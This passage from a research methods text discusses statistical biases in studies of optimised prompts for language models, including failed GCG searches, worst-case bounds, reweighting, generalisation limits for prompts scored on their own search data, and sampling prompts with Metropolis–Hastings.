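The next step is to compare the kept targets with the lost ones. Length, topic and starting probability are easy to compare. Starting probability is how probable the target was before the search changed any tokens, and measuring it takes one run of the model per target. If the two groups differ, the kept prompts don't represent all the targets, but groups that match on these measures could still differ in some way that nobody measured.

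Researchers can then vary the success threshold and the iteration limit. If a result changes steadily as they loosen either one, it would probably change further if the remaining failures were included. They can do one version of this check without new searches if they recorded when each search succeeded. If prompts found in the last ten iterations have fewer removable tokens than those found in the first ten, the targets that were never solved may have fewer still. Success also depends on other settings, such as prompt length. When Cherepanova and Zou lengthened the prompts from 20 to 30 tokens, success on the Wikipedia targets rose from 40% to 67% for Llama 2.

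Finally, researchers can repeat the failed searches with new random seeds. GCG draws its candidates at random, so a search may fail through bad luck. If 53% of searches succeed and luck alone decides which ones, about 53% of the failed searches should succeed on a second attempt. If almost none do, the targets of those searches are harder, and the kept set is more likely to be biased.

| Check | Melamed and colleagues, 2023 | Rakotonirina and colleagues, 2024 | Melamed and colleagues, 2025 |
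|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts and failures | Yes, and all results kept | Set sizes, but not attempts per model | Yes, for every model |
| Kept and lost targets compared | Possible from the full list for Vicuna-7B | Not described | Not described |
| Threshold or iteration limit varied | Readers can apply any threshold to the full list | Not described, though other prompt lengths were tried | Not described |
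| New seeds | Different kinds of starting point, but no repeats described | Not described | Not described |

Kervadec and colleagues ran ten searches from different random starts for each type of fact, but mainly to obtain more prompts. *Talking Nonsense* has the most informative comparison of successes and failures, because it gives success rates by both length and source.

### Worst-case bounds

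Once the number of failures is known, one can calculate how much they could matter without assuming anything about them. On the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, Melamed and colleagues kept 638 of 1,200 prompts. Suppose 90% of those 638 have some property. If none of the 562 missing prompts would have had it, the share over all targets is:

(0.9 × 638) / 1,200 ≈ 48%

If all of them would have had it, the share is:

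(0.9 × 638 + 562) / 1,200 ≈ 95%

The distance between the bounds always equals the share of searches that failed, which is 47 points here. On the base version of Gemma-2-2B, where 1,156 searches succeeded, the same 90% would give a range of only 87% to 90%. Chance variation in the choice of targets would widen the range further, to roughly 45% to 96% for Llama-3.2-3B.

The bounds are too wide to be much use for the Pythia sets. If Rakotonirina and colleagues attempted 5,000 searches on each model, the share of all targets whose prompts have a removable token could be anywhere from 30% to 80% on Pythia-1.4B and from 2% to nearly 100% on Pythia-12B. The data alone therefore can't show whether this share rises or falls with model size once failed targets are included.

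Some properties, such as whether a token is removable, have no meaning for a prompt that never produced the continuation, so their bounds describe the prompts that a longer search would have found. Other properties, such as the number of rare tokens, can be measured in any string. The 2025 searches returned a string even when they missed the threshold, so measuring the 562 rejected strings would show whether they differ from the accepted ones.

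If the missing prompts differ from the kept ones by no more than 20 points, the range for Llama-3.2-3B narrows from 48–95% to 81–95%, but the 20-point limit is hard to justify.

### Repairs and what they assume

To compare models, researchers can restrict the analysis to targets that every model solved. This removes differences in which targets are compared, but the conclusion then applies only to easy targets. Researchers must also assume that success depends only on the target. If prompts with spare tokens are easier to find, the kept prompts will be unrepresentative even for the shared targets.

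Keeping only the target texts for which the search succeeded on every model may leave few texts when there are many models. Suppose all 17 open models in the 2025 study started from the same 1,200 texts. If success on one model were independent of success on the others, only about eight texts would remain. If the same texts were easy for every model, 532 would remain, which is the size of the smallest set of successes for any one model.

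Weighting keeps all the successful prompts but gives more weight to kinds that rarely succeed. The researcher estimates each target's chance of retention from its length, source and starting probability, then weights the prompt by one divided by that chance. As an example, take 100 short targets with a 71% chance of success and 100 long ones with a 10% chance. The search finds 71 prompts for short targets and 10 for long ones. If 80% of the former and 40% of the latter have the property, then:

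unweighted: (0.8 × 71 + 0.4 × 10) / 81 ≈ 75%

weighted: (0.8 × 71/0.71 + 0.4 × 10/0.10) / 200 = 60%

The correct answer is 60% if, among targets of similar length, the successes resemble the failures. Weighting can't correct for differences that the researcher didn't measure, and it fails completely for any kind of target for which no search succeeds. It also reduces precision. The ten prompts for long targets carry half the total weight, so the 81 prompts give only about as much precision as 35 equally weighted ones.

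Researchers can also spend more computation on a random sample of the failures. Suppose they draw 60 of the 562 failed targets for Llama-3.2-3B and search ten times as long. They solve 45, and 27 of the resulting prompts have the property. The estimated share for all failed targets would then be between 45% (27/60) and 70% (42/60), depending on the 15 that remain unsolved. The range for all 1,200 targets would narrow from 48–95% to 69–81%, with about six percentage points of sampling error at either end. The extra searches would take at most as much computation as 600 ordinary ones.

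The 60 targets must be a random sample. Choosing the near misses would save time but bring back the original bias. This method also assumes that a longer search finds the same sort of prompt as a shorter one. Switching to a warm start for the difficult targets would break that assumption, because warm-started prompts often retain the wording of the initial guess.

Researchers should also fix the success threshold, iteration limit and exclusion rules before they look at the results. Otherwise they may choose, even unintentionally, the threshold that gives the clearest pattern. Fixing the rules in advance prevents this extra bias, but not the bias from leaving out failed searches.

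### Scoring a prompt on the data that produced it

A second bias arises when researchers score a prompt on the same data the search used. A search compares thousands of candidates, and some do well partly because they happen to suit those particular examples. The winning prompt's score therefore tends to be better on those examples than on new ones.

Learning theory gives an upper limit on the gap. Before seeing the data, the researcher assigns every possible prompt a prior probability, with the total adding up to at most one. With m independent examples and a permitted failure probability of δ, the gap between accuracy on the examples and true accuracy is at most:

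√((log(1/prior) + log(1/δ)) / 2m)

This holds for all prompts at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so it doesn't matter how the search chose its winner. With a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, the size of RoBERTa's, there are about 3 × 10²³ five-token templates. If all are equally likely beforehand, log(1/prior) is 5 × log 50,265, or about 54.1. With 1,000 examples and δ at 5%, the limit is:

√((54.1 + 3.0) / 2,000) ≈ 0.17

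The template could therefore be up to 17 points less accurate on new examples. For a single template chosen without looking at the data, the limit would be about 4 points. Both figures are upper bounds that allow for bad cases, and the typical gap may be much smaller.

The setting resembles the fact-retrieval experiments of Rakotonirina and colleagues (2023), which used five-token templates and collected 1,000 training facts for each type. An average of about 616 per type remained after they removed facts whose answers weren't in every model's vocabulary, and this smaller number would raise the limit to 22 points. But their published accuracies don't have this bias, because they come from a separate test set. The search also used different batches of training facts to propose and select replacements.

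A more informative prior can give a tighter limit. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, took the prior from a language model, which gives likely text a higher probability than gibberish. They studied prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. For prompts that classify photographs in the large ImageNet dataset, their limit on the error rate was 32%, within six percentage points of the error on test images.

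This helps much less with garbled prompts. The five-token templates from OPT-350M have an average perplexity of about 40,900. At that perplexity, log(1/prior) is 53.1, almost the same as for a random string, and the limit stays at 17 points. A readable template with a perplexity of 50 would lower the limit to 11 points.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tightened the limit further by giving the language model a description of the task before it assigned probabilities to prompts. They optimised readable prompts for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in online comments, using only 150 to 300 examples. The description lowered the best limit on the error rate from 88% (73% after adjusting for different numbers of examples) to 47%.

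Part of that improvement came from the shorter prompt that the search found. But the adjusted limit also fell from 82% to 64% for one fixed, handwritten prompt. Even a limit of 47% is barely informative for a yes-or-no task, and the actual test error was about 11%.

Their results also include a likely case of overfitting. A long prompt optimised only for accuracy had an error of 8.7% on the examples used in the search and 14.1% on the test set. The prompt optimised for the limit, with the task description as prior, had an error of 13.1% on the search examples and 11.2% on the test set. However, the 95% intervals for the test errors overlap, so this is weak evidence that one method generalises better.

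Prompts that imitate a sampled set of outputs can overfit in a similar way. In 2023, Melamed and colleagues optimised each prompt on 100 outputs. They mention a fresh set of 100 outputs only for an experiment with prompts made of numerical vectors rather than tokens. In that experiment, the divergence on fresh outputs fell as the search used more outputs. The 2025 study doesn't mention fresh outputs. If its filter scored prompts on the same outputs as the search, some prompts that scored just below the cut-off of 10 would probably score above it on fresh outputs.

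The simple limit above requires scores with a fixed range, so it doesn't apply to these divergences, which can be arbitrarily large. But rescoring the finished prompt on 100 new outputs takes only 100 runs of the model plus the time to generate the outputs, while one iteration with 256 candidates and 100 outputs takes 25,600 runs. The 2024 study by Rakotonirina and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because each target was one fixed continuation and success meant reproducing it exactly.

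### Sampling prompts instead of taking the best

Even if every search succeeds and the prompts are tested on fresh data, the highest-scoring prompt may be unlike most prompts that work. Researchers can instead draw prompts at random from a distribution that favours those that work. The share of sampled prompts with a given property then estimates how common that property is in the distribution.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues took this approach with the editing method in *BayesPrompt*, published in August 2026. For an answer a, they aim to draw each question q with a probability proportional to:

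P(a, q) = P(a | q) × P(q)

These are the same two terms as in the objective they gave to GCG. They trained a second model to write questions backwards from answers, which supplies the starting question. Each step then proposes replacing one or two tokens (60% of the time), inserting one (20%) or deleting one (20%). If Q(q′ | q) is the probability of proposing question q′ from question q, the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which Wu and Hilton also used, is to accept the proposal with probability:

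min(1, [P(a, q′) × Q(q | q′)] / [P(a, q) × Q(q′ | q)])

If the search is equally likely to propose an edit and its reverse, a question with a higher P(a, q) always replaces the current one, and a question whose log-probability is lower by 2 replaces it about 14% of the time. The search can therefore move from a good prompt to a slightly worse one.

The sampled questions were the most fluent, but the target answers were slightly less probable after them than after the original questions. A language model judged which method's question was most likely to lead to the answer. It chose the sampled question 329 times and questions from the three optimisation methods a combined 42 times.

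That comparison favours sampling in two ways. The judge's instructions included naturalness and foreign characters as criteria, so its scores partly reflected readability. The optimisation methods also started from random tokens, while the sampler started from a fluent question. When GCG with a fluency term had the same kind of start, it came much closer to the sampler, but the sampler was still slightly better on both fluency and the probability of the answer.

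Readable questions also didn't always lead to the target answer. Two of the four sampled questions in the main set of examples appear with a different answer. One asks about "the most racing drivers worldwide today" and appears with Lewis Hamilton instead of Sebastian Vettel.

The samples may also not represent the intended distribution well. Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran the sampler with two ways of proposing edits and found that the average log-probability settled at a similar level. But both versions started with questions from the backward model, so both could have stayed near their starting points. The sampler accepted only about 2% of proposals, which the researchers attribute to good starting questions, but a stuck sampler would also reject most proposals. Starting from very different questions would be a stronger test.

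The study includes only the final question from each run, so it has one sample per answer and can't show how much the working questions for one answer vary. Keeping more questions from each run would be possible, but at a 2% acceptance rate the question changes about once every 50 steps, so 100 changes would take about 5,000 steps. All the results also come from one small model.

Sampling needs no success threshold, so every target can stay in the study. But a run that hasn't converged still returns a question, so this failure is harder to notice than a search that misses its target. Because P(q) gives gibberish almost no weight, we can use these samples to learn about readable questions, but they are little help in studying evil twins. Studying typical garbled prompts would require dropping P(q) or replacing it with equal probabilities for all strings of a given length. *BayesPrompt* didn't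 test whether the sampler works in that much larger space.
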